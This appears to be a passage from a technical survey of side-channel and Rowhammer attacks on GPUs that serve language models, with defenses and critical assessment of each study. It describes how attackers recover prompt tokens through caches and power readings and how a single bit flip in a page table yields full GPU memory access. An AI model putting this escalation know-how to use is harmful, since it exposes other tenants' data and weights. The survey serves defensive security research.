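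An attacker would rarely know as much as this one did. It knew the model, the wording of both settings, the exact task, the order of the requests and which requests came from the same agent. It recorded its reference times on the victim's own GPU, where no third program was running. The attack was also conspicuous, because it raised the victim's median response time from 2.5 to 7.5 seconds. When the attacker took measurements less often, the response time fell to 3.8 seconds, but accuracy fell to 62.5%.

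The simplest defense is to keep untrusted programs off the agent's GPU, which gives up the savings from sharing it. The serving software can also make each step look the same. When Fu and colleagues profiled vLLM, a widely used serving program that combines the experts' work, all 360 decoding steps launched the same sequence of 216 kernels. This is encouraging, but the profile did not cover prefill, which is the stage the attack measures. Padding the work to a constant amount also hid the setting in a simulation on a programmable chip, but it took 108% more active cycles.

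Another option is to take the setting out of the prompt. The researchers let the model propose every action and had a separate program decide whether to ask the user. The final decisions stayed the same in all 48 cases, while the attacker's accuracy fell from 95.8% to 37.5%, counting cases with no answer as errors. However, the program received trusted labels that described each action and whether the user had authorized it. An agent with many tools would need a reliable way to produce those labels.

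### Links between GPUs

A model too large for one GPU has to send intermediate results between GPUs, often over NVLink. In *NVBleed*, Zhang, Marquez and colleagues (2025) studied what programs on different GPUs can learn about each other from a shared NVLink connection. They used a server with eight P100 GPUs and a machine with eight V100s rented from Google.

The attacker repeatedly copied 256 bytes, the size of one full NVLink packet, from one GPU to another and timed each copy. Even a 4-byte transfer by another program could lengthen the copy by more than 10%. The attacker could also read performance counters that add up all the traffic on a link, including other users'. The counters show how much data moves and in which direction, but they are slow to read. Two cooperating programs on the V100 machine sent 70.6 kilobits per second by timing and 1.9 kilobits per second through the counters.

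The researchers first identified programs from a list of eight molecular simulations and ten small neural networks in training. They then tried to tell which of 50 cartoon characters the graphics program Blender was drawing. Timing alone gave an F1 score of 86.9%, and adding the counters raised it to 91.6%. None of the victim programs was a language model. A large language model split across GPUs also produces regular traffic, so an attacker could probably identify one too, but any claim to recover prompts would first need evidence that the traffic depends on the text.

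One attack worked between two virtual machines with separate GPUs, so renting a whole GPU would not have protected the victim. The attacker could not send traffic over the victim's link, so timing did not work. However, cloud customers can usually choose their own GPU driver, and an older driver let the attacker read the counters, which included traffic from the other virtual machine. The attacker used them to identify the Blender characters with an F1 score above 88%.

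NVIDIA has released a driver update that lets administrators restrict the counters, but an attacker who can install an older driver can avoid the restriction. To stop this, the cloud company would have to block the counters from outside the virtual machine. Zhang and colleagues also suggest making the clock less precise, but this would make it harder for developers to measure their own programs, and an attacker might get around it by averaging many measurements.

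Newer links may weaken the timing signal. Contention was less pronounced on the V100 machine, which had three links between the two tested GPUs, than on the P100 server, which had one. Nazaraliyev, Zhang and Abu-Ghazaleh (2026) argue in *PAGE404* that such attacks depend on filling the link, which is difficult at the 900 GB per second of NVIDIA's newer GH200. The counters leak information even when the link isn't full, so faster hardware alone would not stop that leak.

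### A signal from a Rowhammer defense

Memory chips can also cause delays that leak information. *Not So Refreshing* (2025) describes a side channel created by a Rowhammer defense on some GPUs. Such defenses refresh the neighbors of rows that programs open very often. A memory bank can't serve ordinary reads while it refreshes a row, so a program sharing the memory may detect the pause, which is a sign that another program has been using the bank heavily.

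The pauses depend on how heavily programs use the memory, so they may reveal what type of program is running, but that is far less information than the text it processes. Every program on a GPU adds to the count of opened rows, so the signal would be harder to interpret on a busy GPU. Switching off the defense would remove the pauses but leave the memory more exposed to bit flips. On another GPU, an attacker would first have to find out whether the memory uses the same defense, and then how much activity triggers it and how long the pause lasts.

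### How well MIG separates users

NVIDIA advertises complete isolation between MIG partitions, and this isolation stopped the time-slicing attack. When Fu and colleagues ran their timing program in a neighboring partition, it detected no activity from the victim.

Other attacks exploit hardware that MIG does not divide. *TunneLs for Bootlegging* (2023) showed that the partitions share the last-level TLB, so a program in one partition can displace another partition's address translations. Sharing the TLB would not by itself let the TLB attack in *MoEcho* work across partitions, because the attacker would still have to read the victim's copy of the weights.

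*Behind Bars* (2026) found a leak between cache partitions that involves memory barriers, instructions that make a program wait until its earlier memory operations finish. *Privacy Leakage from Recurrent State in LLM Inference* (Fu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reports that the *Behind Bars* attack could identify which language model was running, estimate the length of its text, and distinguish between prompts of equal length in a mixture-of-experts model. The same paper describes another attack, Veiled Pathways, which identified a language model in another partition from the amount of traffic on the shared PCIe link.

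*PAGE404* examined the GH200, which connects a CPU and a Hopper GPU so that GPU programs can use the CPU's memory directly. The GPU reaches that memory more slowly than its own, so the system moves frequently used data into GPU memory. Hardware counters track how often the GPU accesses each 2 MB region. After 256 accesses, the driver moves the most recently used 64 KB page. The whole GPU has only 256 of these counters, and all MIG partitions share them.

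When one program uses many regions of CPU memory, it takes over counters that were tracking another program's regions. The second program can detect this because its own page fails to move when it should. Two cooperating programs in different partitions used this effect to send about 8,500 bits per second with a 1.5% error rate. Nazaraliyev and colleagues also used it to tell ten small programs apart with about 94% accuracy, but they first had to modify those programs to use CPU memory. A language model that fits entirely in the GPU's own memory would presumably not use these counters.

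The second leak in *PAGE404* does affect language models. One driver serves all the partitions, and when a victim starts kernels or allocates memory, the driver takes longer to move the attacker's pages. The researchers measured these delays and identified which of 20 language models was running with up to 94% accuracy. They also estimated how many tokens Gemma 3 1B, a small Google model, had processed, with an average error of 4.6 tokens.

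These results probably overstate the danger to a commercial service. The clearest signals appeared when the victim's program started, loaded its model and shut down. The attacker estimated the number of tokens by looking for the shutdown that followed the answer to a single prompt. A commercial server keeps its model loaded and processes many requests together, so one user's answer would not end with a shutdown. The researchers also had only 20 prompts for estimating token counts.

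NVIDIA told the researchers that it did not consider the leak a security issue, partly because it was coarse. Nazaraliyev and colleagues suggest closing it by giving each partition its own counters, which would require new hardware. If seven partitions split 256 counters evenly, each would get about 36, so the system could track far less of each program's data. They also suggest separating the driver's work for each partition. NVIDIA's virtual GPUs come close to this, but they do not support the ARM processor in the GH200, and the delays might move to the software that manages the virtual GPUs.

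### A private session in the power reading

Under MIG, users also get a single power reading for the whole GPU. The recurrent-state attack uses this reading to observe a delay in the victim's own computation, so the attacker does not have to run a program on the GPU.

Some newer models replace part of the key-value cache with a recurrent state, a fixed-size set of numbers that the model updates with every token. Each number mixes information from many tokens, so a service cannot delete one fact by removing one entry. Fu and colleagues showed that private information can survive there for a long time. They gave Qwen3.5-2B an invented user's history containing one of four possible private facts, then continued with 24 turns of public conversation. A classifier that read less than 0.2% of the recurrent state still picked the right fact 42.2% of the time, compared with 21.1% on conversations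 that were the same except for the private details.

That experiment gave the classifier direct access to part of the state. In the GPU attack, the victim was Granite-4.0-H-Tiny, a mixture-of-experts model with a recurrent state, in a MIG partition of an A100. The attacker had the model continue a private session with harmless public text, in the same batch as 15 identical copies of a public session. The 15 copies all used the same experts. If the private history led the router to other experts, the GPU had to run those too, and the batch took longer:

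extra work = number of experts that only the private session used, added up over all layers and tokens

For eight tokens in 40 layers with six experts each, the public copies alone needed 40 × 8 × 6 = 1,920 pieces of expert work. In a validation test, adding a private session increased this by between 209 and 465 pieces. The GPU's power use drops when a batch ends, so the attacker could estimate how long the work took by reading the power every 20 milliseconds. The attacker repeated the measurement with four different public sessions and used the results to estimate the user's age.

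The researchers tested this on 60 synthetic authors from a set of online comments. In the first experiment, only the recurrent state came from the private history, and the average error was 7.8 years, compared with 11.3 years for always guessing the median age. The second experiment was closer to a real service, because the victim kept its complete session and one unprivileged account both sent the public text and read the power. The error in that experiment was 9.6 years, only slightly lower than the error from guessing the median.

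This leak is weak for the effort it takes. The first experiment took more than five minutes of measurement per author, and the attacker needed fresh calibration in the same session. The service in the second experiment let the attacker add text to other people's sessions without seeing the contents, which few real services would allow. The researchers recovered private facts more reliably from power traces of a programmable chip, but that attack requires physical access to the device.

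An operator can hide the power reading from tenants, as NVIDIA recommended for MIG after an earlier power attack. Tenants would then lose a way to monitor their own work. The service can also clear the recurrent state at the end of each session, but it would then have to reprocess the whole history when the user returned.

### Moving an attack to another GPU

Nobody has shown any of these five attacks running unchanged on a wide range of chips. An attacker with a different GPU would have to repeat at least some of the measurements.

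| Attack | GPUs tested | Main victims | What to measure again |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MoEcho* | A6000 | DeepSeek-V2 Lite | Size of the TLB, memory covered by each entry, position of the experts in memory |
| *PolicySniff* | A100 | Qwen3-30B-A3B | Kernel times with and without a victim, reference times for every task |
| *NVBleed* | P100, V100 | Simulations, small neural networks, Blender | Number and layout of the links, copy times on an idle link |
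| *PAGE404* | GH200 | 20 language models, other programs | Number of counters and their threshold, normal delay in the driver |
| Recurrent-state attack | A100 | Granite-4.0-H-Tiny | Time added by extra experts, delay between the work and the power reading |

*NVBleed* is the only one of the five with results from two GPU generations. The leak appeared on both, but which machine was more vulnerable changed with the number of GPUs the victim used. When the victim used two GPUs, the best F1 score for identifying programs from timing alone was 96.8% on the V100 machine and 82.7% on the P100 server. When it used eight, the best score was 73.4% on the V100s and 82.3% on the P100s. The two machines also connected their GPUs in different patterns, so the difference cannot be attributed to generation alone.

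Results can differ even between machines with the same type of chip. When Nazaraliyev and colleagues trained a classifier on one provider's GH200 and tested it on another's, it identified the language model 72% of the time, compared with 94% on a single system and 5% expected from guessing. The two machines had different versions of the driver and of NVIDIA's programming tools.

Some of an attacker's preparation depends on the model rather than the chip. To learn how experts relate to words, Ding and colleagues ran DeepSeek-V2 Lite on known text and recorded in software which experts it used. Collecting the data for reconstructing answers took up to 193 hours, but the same data worked for attacks on both a CPU and a GPU. An attacker who moved to a new GPU could reuse the data and would need only a new way to observe the experts.

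## Leaks seen from outside the GPU: shared chips, power and heat

Most attacks in the previous section needed a program on the victim's GPU or on one linked to it. An attacker can also work from outside the GPU, using a program on the computer's CPU, readings from power and temperature sensors, or control of the whole server. Two attacks on caches recovered words from prompts and answers. Power and temperature readings have mostly revealed what kind of model is running.

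### A lookup that depends on the text

The two cache attacks exploit the first step in processing any token. A model's embedding table contains one row of numbers for each token in its vocabulary. To process the token "fever", the model first reads that token's row. Pustelnik and colleagues identified GPT-2's tokens from the numbers that this step left behind in registers. A cache attacker only has to find out which row the model read, not the numbers in it.

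During decoding, the model feeds each new token back into itself, so it looks up the tokens of its answer as well as those of the prompt. It looks up the prompt's tokens in a batch and the answer's tokens one at a time. An observer can therefore learn the words of both, but the word order of only the answer.

### Watching a Mac's GPU from its CPU

On Apple's M-series chips, the CPU and GPU have private caches but also share a system-level cache. *SLAC* (Xu, Roy and colleagues, 2026) showed that an ordinary program on the CPU can use this shared cache to monitor a language model running on the GPU.

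The tests covered only the M1. Its 8 MB system-level cache has 4,096 sets with 16 slots each, and each slot holds 128 bytes. The hardware assigns each piece of memory to one set. As in attacks on a GPU's L2 cache, the attacker fills the cache with their own data and later measures how long it takes to read back. When the GPU reads a row of the embedding table, it pushes some of the attacker's data out of the row's sets, so slow reads show which sets the victim used.

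An attacker using only the CPU takes about 7 milliseconds to fill the shared cache. Data that the CPU reads stays in its private cache until newer data pushes it out, so the attacker has to load extra data to move it into the shared cache. Data that the GPU reads goes straight into the shared cache, so an attacker who can also run programs on the GPU can fill it in 0.7 milliseconds, with less noise. Timing the reads takes about 5 milliseconds in both versions of the attack.

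Background activity, such as drawing the screen, typically displaces one to four slots per set even when no model is running. Xu and colleagues measured this background and subtracted it. They also grouped the sets that hold each row. In TinyLlama, a model with 1.1 billion weights, a row fills 4 KB and covers 32 sets, so the cache has 128 groups. GPT-2 Medium, with 0.35 billion weights, has rows half that size and therefore 256 groups.

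Each group contains about 250 of the 32,000 tokens in TinyLlama's vocabulary, so knowing the group is not enough to identify the token. For answers, the attacker considers only the 3,000 most common tokens, which leaves about 23 per group. They then use their own copy of the model to find which candidate is most likely to follow the words recovered so far. For example, if those words are "take the tablet with" and the group contains "water", "index" and "north", the attacker chooses "water".

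In prompts, the attacker looks for one keyword from a prepared list of 1,000 diseases or 100 stock tickers. Most keywords have several tokens and use several groups. The attacker picks a keyword whose groups were all active, choosing at random if several fit.

| Correctly recovered | TinyLlama, CPU only | TinyLlama, CPU and GPU | GPT-2 Medium, CPU only | GPT-2 Medium, CPU and GPU |
|---|---|---|---|---|
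| Disease in the prompt | 76.3% | 91.5% | 78.2% | 93.4% |
| Stock ticker in the prompt | 80.5% | 94.2% | 81.2% | 94.8% |
| Tokens in medical answers | 70.5% | 75.7% | 79.2% | 83.6% |
| Tokens in financial answers | 73.4% | 78.7% | 85.3% | 88.9% |

Guessing would find the right disease 0.1% of the time and the right ticker 1% of the time, so even the CPU-only attack reveals a lot. The answers are harder to recover because errors accumulate. The attacker identified the right group for at least 98.8% of the answer's tokens, but one wrong word makes wrong candidates look more likely in the next steps.

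The experiment favored the attacker. Each prompt contained exactly one keyword from the list, and a longer prompt would activate more groups and make more wrong keywords fit. The attacker also filled the cache before each lookup and read it right afterward. In an ordinary session, the model's next layers start immediately and send about 2 GB of weights through the same 8 MB cache, which the attacker needs about 5 milliseconds to read. A real attacker would presumably have to slow the victim down or find some other way to measure before the traces disappear.

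Xu and colleagues also attacked a graph neural network, which makes predictions about connected data such as social networks. They recovered more than 90% of the connections in five datasets, but had to average 1,000 to 4,000 runs to get clean measurements.

### When the CPU does the lookup

A separate graphics card has its own caches, which a program on the CPU cannot probe in this way, but many programs for running models on personal computers do the embedding lookup on the CPU even when the card does the rest. Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) exploited this in *I Know What You Said*, using a PC with an Intel CPU and an NVIDIA RTX 3060.

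This attack is more precise than SLAC because it identifies a single token instead of a group of candidates. When two programs open the same model file, the operating system can keep one copy in memory for both. The attacker removes a row of that copy from the CPU's caches, waits, and times a read of the row. A fast read means the victim's program has just used it.

The measurements still miss some tokens and add false ones. A model produces tokens at a fairly steady pace, so a gap suggests a missing token, and an extra signal between two regular ones suggests a false one. Gao and colleagues trained one language model to repair answers using this timing, and another to put the prompt's tokens in order using the repaired answer as context.

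They tested five models with roughly 3 to 10 billion weights, including Llama 3.1 8B and Gemma 2 9B. On average, the recovered answers were 94.8% similar to the originals and the recovered prompts 82.7%, measured by the character edits needed to correct them. Long prompts were much harder to recover because the number of possible token orders grows quickly with length. Similarity fell to between 32% and 34% for prompts of about 200 tokens.

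Gao and colleagues also report an average score of 98.0% for similarity in meaning between the recovered and original prompts. This measure is generous, because in a separate test, prompts they reconstructed from the answers alone still scored 91.5%. Adding the cache measurements of the prompt raised that score to 96.9%, and raised similarity in characters much more, from 55.2% to 76.2%. An answer often reveals the subject of the question, so the cache mainly adds exact words, such as names.

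The attack worked against all ten programs tested when the model ran on the CPU, and against nine when the GPU did most of the computation. The exception was Hugging Face's Transformers, which performed the lookup on the GPU.

Another defense is to give each program a separate copy of the model in memory. In llama.cpp, this made loading 17% slower and used nearly 32% more memory when at least two copies of the model were running. The defense also fails if the operating system merges identical memory pages back together. Gao and colleagues prefer to restrict which programs can share the model's memory, but found that local serving software lacked such controls.

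### What power and temperature reveal

Computation uses energy and produces heat. NVIDIA's GPUs have power and temperature sensors that users can often read without administrator rights. *Energon* (Chaudhuri, Shukla and colleagues, 2025) used these readings to identify transformers, the type of neural network behind most current language models.

The language models studied have an encoder, which processes the whole input, and a decoder, which then produces the output one token at a time. On a GTX 1660 Ti, a laptop GPU, the power drawn by a small model rose to 6 watts while the encoder ran and 20 watts while the decoder ran. The power climbed in steps as the output grew, because each new token required more computation. Larger models drew more power. An older kind of image network drew a steady 27.5 watts.

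The main tests used an A40, a data-center GPU. For each model, Chaudhuri and colleagues made 100 recordings of 120 seconds, with about seven readings per second, and kept a fifth of them for testing. Their classifier identified the model family with 95.00% accuracy for eight language models and 91.25% for eight vision models. Four of the eight language models were versions of Google's T5, which makes the language figure less impressive. If the classifier only had to name the family, always answering "T5" would have been right half the time. The other four were translation models, and none of the eight was a chatbot. Most chatbots have only a decoder, so their power use would follow a different pattern.

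These results give almost no evidence that an observer could recover prompts. Identifying one of eight equally likely models takes 3 bits of information, while a single token from a vocabulary of 32,000 can carry about 15. At seven readings per second, one reading can cover the work on several tokens. An observer might learn when a request arrived and roughly how long the answer took. In the power attack on recurrent states, the attacker could add text to the victim's session but still got only a rough estimate of the user's age.

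Knowing a model's design can still help an attacker build a substitute. In the same study, images designed to fool a substitute vision model also fooled the original about 93% of the time.

Chaudhuri and colleagues assume that the attacker and the victim use separate virtual machines on a GPU divided with MIG. The A40 does not support MIG, so the results from that chip do not directly test this arrangement. The attack still identified details of the models' design with over 89% accuracy when other processes were running. NVIDIA told the researchers that operators should disable the readings under both MIG and confidential computing.

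A GPU's changing electric currents also produce electromagnetic waves, which someone nearby could record with an antenna. Disabling the sensors would not prevent this, since the attacker uses their own equipment. *Blueprint, Bootstrap, and Bridge* (Gu, Valdez and colleagues, 2025) lists one such attack, *Graphics Peeping Unit* (Zhan and colleagues, 2022), among the known threats to NVIDIA GPUs.

### Which attacks can move to another chip

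SLAC depends on a cache that the CPU and GPU share. An ordinary graphics card doesn't share a cache with the CPU, so the attack cannot be adapted to one. Gao and colleagues suggest that a program running on the card could watch the lookup through the card's own cache, but that would be a different attack and would require the attacker to already have access to the GPU.

Xu and colleagues expect SLAC to work on the M1 Pro, M1 Max and M2 once an attacker measures the cache again on each chip. The M3 would be harder to attack because Apple changed how its GPU manages memory. Intel and AMD also sell chips that combine a CPU and a GPU, but their caches follow different rules, so an attacker would probably need a new version of SLAC. None of these predictions has been tested yet.

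The attack by Gao and colleagues depends on the CPU and the software, so the model of graphics card should matter little. It worked on three Intel CPUs from successive generations. But a software update that moves the lookup to the GPU would stop it without any change to the hardware.

Every chip uses energy when it computes, so power and heat leak some information on all of them. Recordings from one GPU don't carry over as easily to another, because a model that draws 80 watts on one might draw 200 on the other, and cooling affects both temperature and power. An attacker would normally have to record the candidate models again on the new GPU, or at least on a similar one.

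### What confidential computing protects

With the Hopper generation, NVIDIA introduced a confidential-computing mode meant to keep customers' data from the cloud operator. Gu and colleagues studied the mode on an H100. Because NVIDIA publishes few details and keeps much of the software closed, they traced the driver's communication with the GPU to work out what the mode does.

The GPU's protection works only with a confidential virtual machine, whose memory the CPU encrypts with a key that the operator does not have. To send data to the GPU, software in the virtual machine encrypts it again and places it in a buffer outside the protected memory. The GPU copies the data over the PCIe link and decrypts it internally. Results return the same way. *PipeLLM* (2024) identifies the encryption as AES-GCM, a standard method that also reveals tampering.

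The sources disagree about whether data stays encrypted in GPU memory. Asad and Grunseid (2026), in *Benchmarking Confidential Computing Performance on NVIDIA Blackwell GPUs*, say it does. Gu and colleagues say it must be unencrypted there because the GPU has to compute with it. Their account is more convincing, since they traced where the GPU decrypts the data. A barrier protects the data there by blocking the operator from reading most of the GPU's memory.

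A similar barrier hides the GPU's control registers, which configure the chip. When Gu and colleagues tried to read these registers from the host computer, 7.94% of the reads returned a nonzero value in normal mode, but only 0.02% did in confidential mode. The nonzero reads in confidential mode came from 1,042 locations, and the researchers want NVIDIA to explain what these locations do.

The mode also erases protected GPU memory when software frees it. This should prevent the older leaks from main GPU memory, but the mode does not necessarily clear local memory or registers between kernels.

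Before sending any secrets, customers need evidence that the GPU is genuine and runs the expected firmware. Attestation provides this evidence. NVIDIA puts a unique secret key in each GPU during manufacturing. The GPU computes cryptographic fingerprints of its firmware and settings and puts them in a report. It signs the report with a second key, which its certificates link to the first. The customer's software checks that the certificates lead back to NVIDIA and that NVIDIA has not revoked them, then compares the fingerprints with the values NVIDIA expects.

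Attestation can detect altered firmware, but it cannot show that genuine firmware has no leaks. Forough and colleagues add that protecting the model does not automatically protect everything connected to it. An AI agent might run on a protected GPU and still send a customer's documents to an unprotected database.

Models that run across several GPUs also need protection for the traffic between them. On the H100, NVIDIA's multi-GPU mode encrypts the PCIe link but leaves NVLink traffic unencrypted to avoid slowing it down. The Blackwell generation added NVLink encryption.

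### What an operator can still see

Encrypting a message does not hide its length or when the software sent it. In tests by Gu and colleagues, the driver encrypted the contents of its commands to the GPU but left their headers readable. An operator could follow the progress of commands and sometimes infer their type. The operator might also make the GPU skip, repeat or reorder commands by changing the unprotected markers that show which command comes next.

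Timing revealed the size of some transfers. Gu and colleagues recorded 4,394 transfers between the driver and the processor that manages the GPU. Those of 4,096 bytes took noticeably longer than those of 8 to 256 bytes.

These transfers were part of the driver's management work, and the researchers did not recover any prompts, answers or weights. They also could not fully check the path that carries prompts and weights, because NVIDIA has not published the software that handles it.

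Language models probably leak some information through the timing of their output. Serving software normally copies each new token from the GPU to the CPU, so an operator who sees a regular series of encrypted transfers could estimate how long the answer is and how fast it was generated. Forough and colleagues list leaks during token generation as an unsolved problem for confidential computing.

Power use also remains informative in confidential mode because the computation still determines most of the power the GPU draws. Asad and Grunseid found that confidential mode did not increase the GPU's energy use, and sometimes lowered it because the GPU spent more time waiting. Disabling the sensors hides power use from other customers, but the operator can measure the electricity going into the server.

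Confidential mode closes some side channels by disabling kernel profiling and restricting precise timing functions on the GPU. Without profiling, an attacker could not collect the thread counts that Ding and colleagues used to identify illnesses in prompts. But some clocks still work, and Asad and Grunseid used one on the GPU for their measurements.

NVIDIA excludes some attacks from the mode's protection. An operator can always shut the service down, and the mode does not cover sophisticated physical attacks, such as opening the GPU's package to probe its memory. Gu and colleagues consider such physical attacks difficult and likely to destroy the chip.

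The CPU may be an easier target. The confidential virtual machine holds all the data before it reaches the GPU, and researchers have found many flaws in both AMD's and Intel's versions. TEE.fail, a physical attack published in 2025, targeted the connection between a server's CPU and its memory and extracted keys that the CPU uses for attestation. With these keys, a dishonest operator could make an unprotected machine look like a protected one.

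### What the protection costs

Asad and Grunseid measured the overhead of confidential mode by running the same work with the mode on and off on a server with eight B200 GPUs. They did not test whether the protection was secure. Both work for Confidential.ai, which appears to have an interest in a low figure.

With well-chosen settings, MiniMax-M2.7, a mixture-of-experts model with 229 billion weights, ran only about 1.5% slower on four GPUs and about 3% slower on eight. With unmodified serving software, the slowdown could reach 30 to 40%. Training on eight GPUs was 10 to 13% slower.

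Much of the difference comes from how the software starts kernels. Each start took 3.45 microseconds in normal mode and 15.7 in confidential mode, where the command had to pass through an encrypted channel. In a test program that imitated one step of decoding with about 181 kernels, confidential mode increased the time from 2.6 to 6.4 milliseconds. The software can avoid most of this delay by recording the whole sequence in advance and starting it with a single command. The same step then took 2.50 milliseconds in normal mode and 2.59 in confidential mode.

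Communication between GPUs is harder to speed up. The GPUs encrypt everything they send over NVLink, so the slowdown grows with the amount of data they exchange. This is why MiniMax-M2.7 lost more speed on eight GPUs than on four. Asad and Grunseid recommend splitting a model across no more GPUs than it needs. In confidential mode, four GPUs ran MiniMax-M2.7 at 94% of the speed of eight, so the cheaper setup was only slightly slower.

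## Flipping bits in GPU memory

Rowhammer lets an attacker change someone else's data, not just read or infer it as the leaks in the previous sections do. The attacker's program reads its own part of GPU memory so often that bits flip in memory it has no permission to write. In 2025, researchers produced eight such flips on an NVIDIA graphics card. By August 2026, they could produce tens of thousands, and a single well-placed flip could give them control of the whole computer.

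### How reading one row changes another

Opening a row of memory slightly disturbs the electric charges that store bits in the rows beside it. Thousands of openings in quick succession can make a weak cell gain or lose enough charge to hold the wrong value. Researchers use "aggressor" for the row that the attacker keeps opening and "victim" for the row whose bits change.

Refreshing a row restores its charges, so the attacker has to open the aggressor enough times between two refreshes of the victim to flip a bit. In GDDR6, the GPU's memory controller sends a refresh command about every 1.9 microseconds. Each command restores some of the rows, and the standard allows 32 milliseconds for all of them. On the four cards tested in *GPUThor*, the lowest number of openings that flipped a bit was between 12,300 and 15,800. *GDDRHammer* (Hu, Brown and colleagues, 2026) reports about 13,000 rounds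 for hammering on one side of the victim and about 8,500 for hammering on both. DDR3, an older kind of computer memory with larger cells spaced farther apart, took about 139,000.

Memory makers added Target Row Refresh (TRR) to stop these attacks. The memory chip keeps a short list of rows that programs open often and refreshes their neighbors early. On the A6000, the list seems to hold about 16 rows per bank. Attackers get around TRR by also opening many decoy rows. The decoys fill the list, so the aggressor often stays off it and the victim does not get its early refresh. But each decoy takes time that the attacker could have spent opening the aggressor.

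### Why GPUs looked harder to attack

Researchers had flipped bits in CPU memory for more than ten years before anyone did so on a separate graphics card. *GPUHammer* (Lin et al.) lists the obstacles, and later papers report another.

The first was that NVIDIA does not publish how addresses map to banks and rows, and even administrators cannot see the GPU's physical addresses. An attacker needs to find rows in the same bank and alternate between them, because a row stays open until the bank opens a different one, and rereading an open row does not disturb its neighbors. Lin and colleagues worked out the layout by timing pairs of reads. Alternating between two rows takes longer when they are in the same bank, since the bank must close one row to open the other.

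Lin and colleagues could reuse this map because the GPU usually placed a large block of memory the same way each time. In *GeForge*, Wan, Guo and colleagues (2026) found that the placement changes with the operating system, the driver and the CPU. They avoided remapping everything by recognizing each page from the places it occupies in the L2 cache.

Even a correct map of the addresses does not show which rows are physically next to each other. Hu and colleagues tested which rows could flip bits they already knew to be weak, and found exactly two for each bit. The two rows had consecutive addresses, but on the cards tested these could be as many as 15 rows away from the address of the row containing the weak bit.

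Reading GPU memory also takes about five times as long as reading CPU memory, and the shorter refresh period leaves less time to attack. Lin and colleagues measured a refresh period of only 22 milliseconds on the A6000. A single thread could open rows about 100,000 times in that period. Split among an aggressor row and 23 decoys, those openings came to about 4,200 per row, far too few to flip a bit. With many threads, the researchers got close to the memory's limit of 500,000 openings per period, which was enough to flip the weakest bits.

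When many threads run at once, they drift out of step with each other and with the refresh commands. TRR is easier to evade when the attack keeps a steady rhythm, so Lin and colleagues added short delays to keep the threads in time. Hu and colleagues found that TRR on the A6000 detects openings during only part of each refresh interval, so they controlled when the aggressor's threads ran and let the decoys' threads run in any order.

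The remaining obstacle was that GPUs merge requests. If several threads request data from the same row, the memory controller may open the row once and serve them all. This saves time for ordinary programs, but an attacker who requests the aggressor row five times may open it only once. *GPUThor* detected merging by timing a round of nine requests, which took 484 nanoseconds when every request opened a row and 469 when some of them merged. It used this test to find conditions under which the GPU keeps the requests separate.

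### From 8 flips to 57,000

All five attacks have results on the RTX A6000, which has 48 GB of GDDR6 memory in 384 banks. Each bank holds an eighth of a gigabyte, so the 8 flips *GPUHammer* found in four banks come to 16 per gigabyte. The rates below are from *GPUThor*, with ECC off.

| Attack | Year | Flips per GB on the A6000 | What it added |
|---|---|---|---|
| *GPUHammer* | 2025 | 16 | First flips on a separate graphics card |
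| *GDDRHammer* | 2026 | 758 | Hammering from both sides; access to CPU memory |
| *GeForge* | 2026 | 18 | Flips on a gaming card; forged page tables |
| *GPUBreach* | 2026 | 45 | Control of the computer with the IOMMU on |
| *GPUThor* | 2026 | 114,488 | Uneven hammering; attacks with ECC on |

The first four rates come from each attack's own paper, and the researchers used different cards. Hu and colleagues tested 17 A6000s and flipped bits on 16 of them, at rates from 233 to 4,051 flips per gigabyte. Since two cards of the same model can differ seventeenfold, the gaps between 16, 18 and 45 are weak evidence of which attack is better.

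Comparing methods on a single card is more reliable than comparing them across cards. On their A6000, Hu and colleagues found 11 bit flips in four banks with the code from *GPUHammer* and 379 with their own method. They also sped up the search by hammering six banks at once.

In *GeForge*, Wan and colleagues found more than 1,100 bit flips on the RTX 3060, a common gaming card. Their method was meant to open the aggressor row more often than the decoy rows. *GPUThor* argues that the GPU merged many of the extra requests, which would explain why *GeForge* did barely better on the A6000 than *GPUHammer*.

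*GPUThor* kept the requests separate and also measured how often TRR acts. TRR appears to refresh a victim only about once in 72 refresh commands, whereas earlier researchers had assumed it could do so at every command. This gave the attackers much more freedom in dividing their time between the aggressor and the decoys.

The thresholds help explain the size of the improvement. With a refresh command every 1.9 microseconds, an attack that opens the aggressor once per command reaches about 16,800 openings in 32 milliseconds, not much more than the 12,300 that the A6000's weakest bits need. *GPUThor* reached about 110,000, which is probably enough to flip many ordinary cells too. On the researchers' own A6000, the older method flipped 22 bits in four banks and the new one flipped 57,247. The other three cards on which the new method worked had between 72,000 and 378,000 flips per gigabyte.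 The best-known attack on DDR4, a common type of CPU memory, reached 550,000.

More flips make an attack faster, because an attacker spends most of the time looking for a bit in a useful place. The researchers took over GPU memory on the A6000 in 21.9 hours with the older hammering method and in 1.1 minutes with the new one. With the new method, someone who rents a share of a card for an hour would have ample time.

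### How a page table turns one flip into full access

Flipping a bit in a model's weights can ruin its answers, but flipping one in a page table can give the attacker access to all the GPU's memory. Each entry in the table holds the number of a physical page. Suppose one of the attacker's entries contains page number 66, or 01000010 in binary. If the third bit from the left flips, the number becomes 01100010, or 98, and the attacker's program can now read and write page 98.

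If page 98 contains another of the attacker's page tables, the program can edit that table like any other data. The attacker writes a physical page number into it, reads or changes that page, and then repeats this for the next page. No more hammering is needed after the first flip, because the GPU uses the forged entries to translate addresses.

The hard part is getting page tables into the right places. One must occupy the row with the weak bit, and another must be where the changed entry will point. NVIDIA's driver groups page tables in 2 MB regions and puts the first region far from users' data. The driver takes another region only when the first is full, and this one comes from the memory that programs use, where an attacker can hammer the rows around it.

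Lin, Yan and colleagues (2026) calculated in *GPUBreach* that filling one region would normally take 256 GB of memory, because the region holds about 131,000 entries of 16 bytes and each entry normally stands for a 2 MB page. They made the driver use smaller pages, and then needed only about 1 GB. They also had to know when the driver created a new region. If GPU memory is almost full, creating one pushes other data out to the CPU's memory, which causes a delay that the attacker's program can measure.

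In *GDDRHammer*, only about 9% of the flips were usable for this attack, because the flip had to change one of 16 particular bits in a 128-bit entry and the aggressor had to be in memory that the attacker owned. Once Hu and colleagues had found a suitable bit, the rest of the attack took an average of 63 seconds over 100 trials.

Wan and colleagues aimed one level higher, at the page directory, whose entries point to the page tables. A bit flip there can direct the GPU to a block of ordinary data that the attacker has filled with forged entries. The GPU then uses the block as a page table, so the attacker controls every entry from the start.

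An attacker with access to all of GPU memory can reach the data of everyone who shares the card. *GPUBreach* demonstrated this on a time-sliced A6000 by reading secret keys while NVIDIA's cryptographic library was using them and by copying a language model's weights out of GPU memory. It also showed that changing one instruction in the library that multiplies matrices cut the accuracy of machine-learning models from as much as 80% to zero. Reloading the weights would not fix this, because the attack does not change them.

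### What the IOMMU stops

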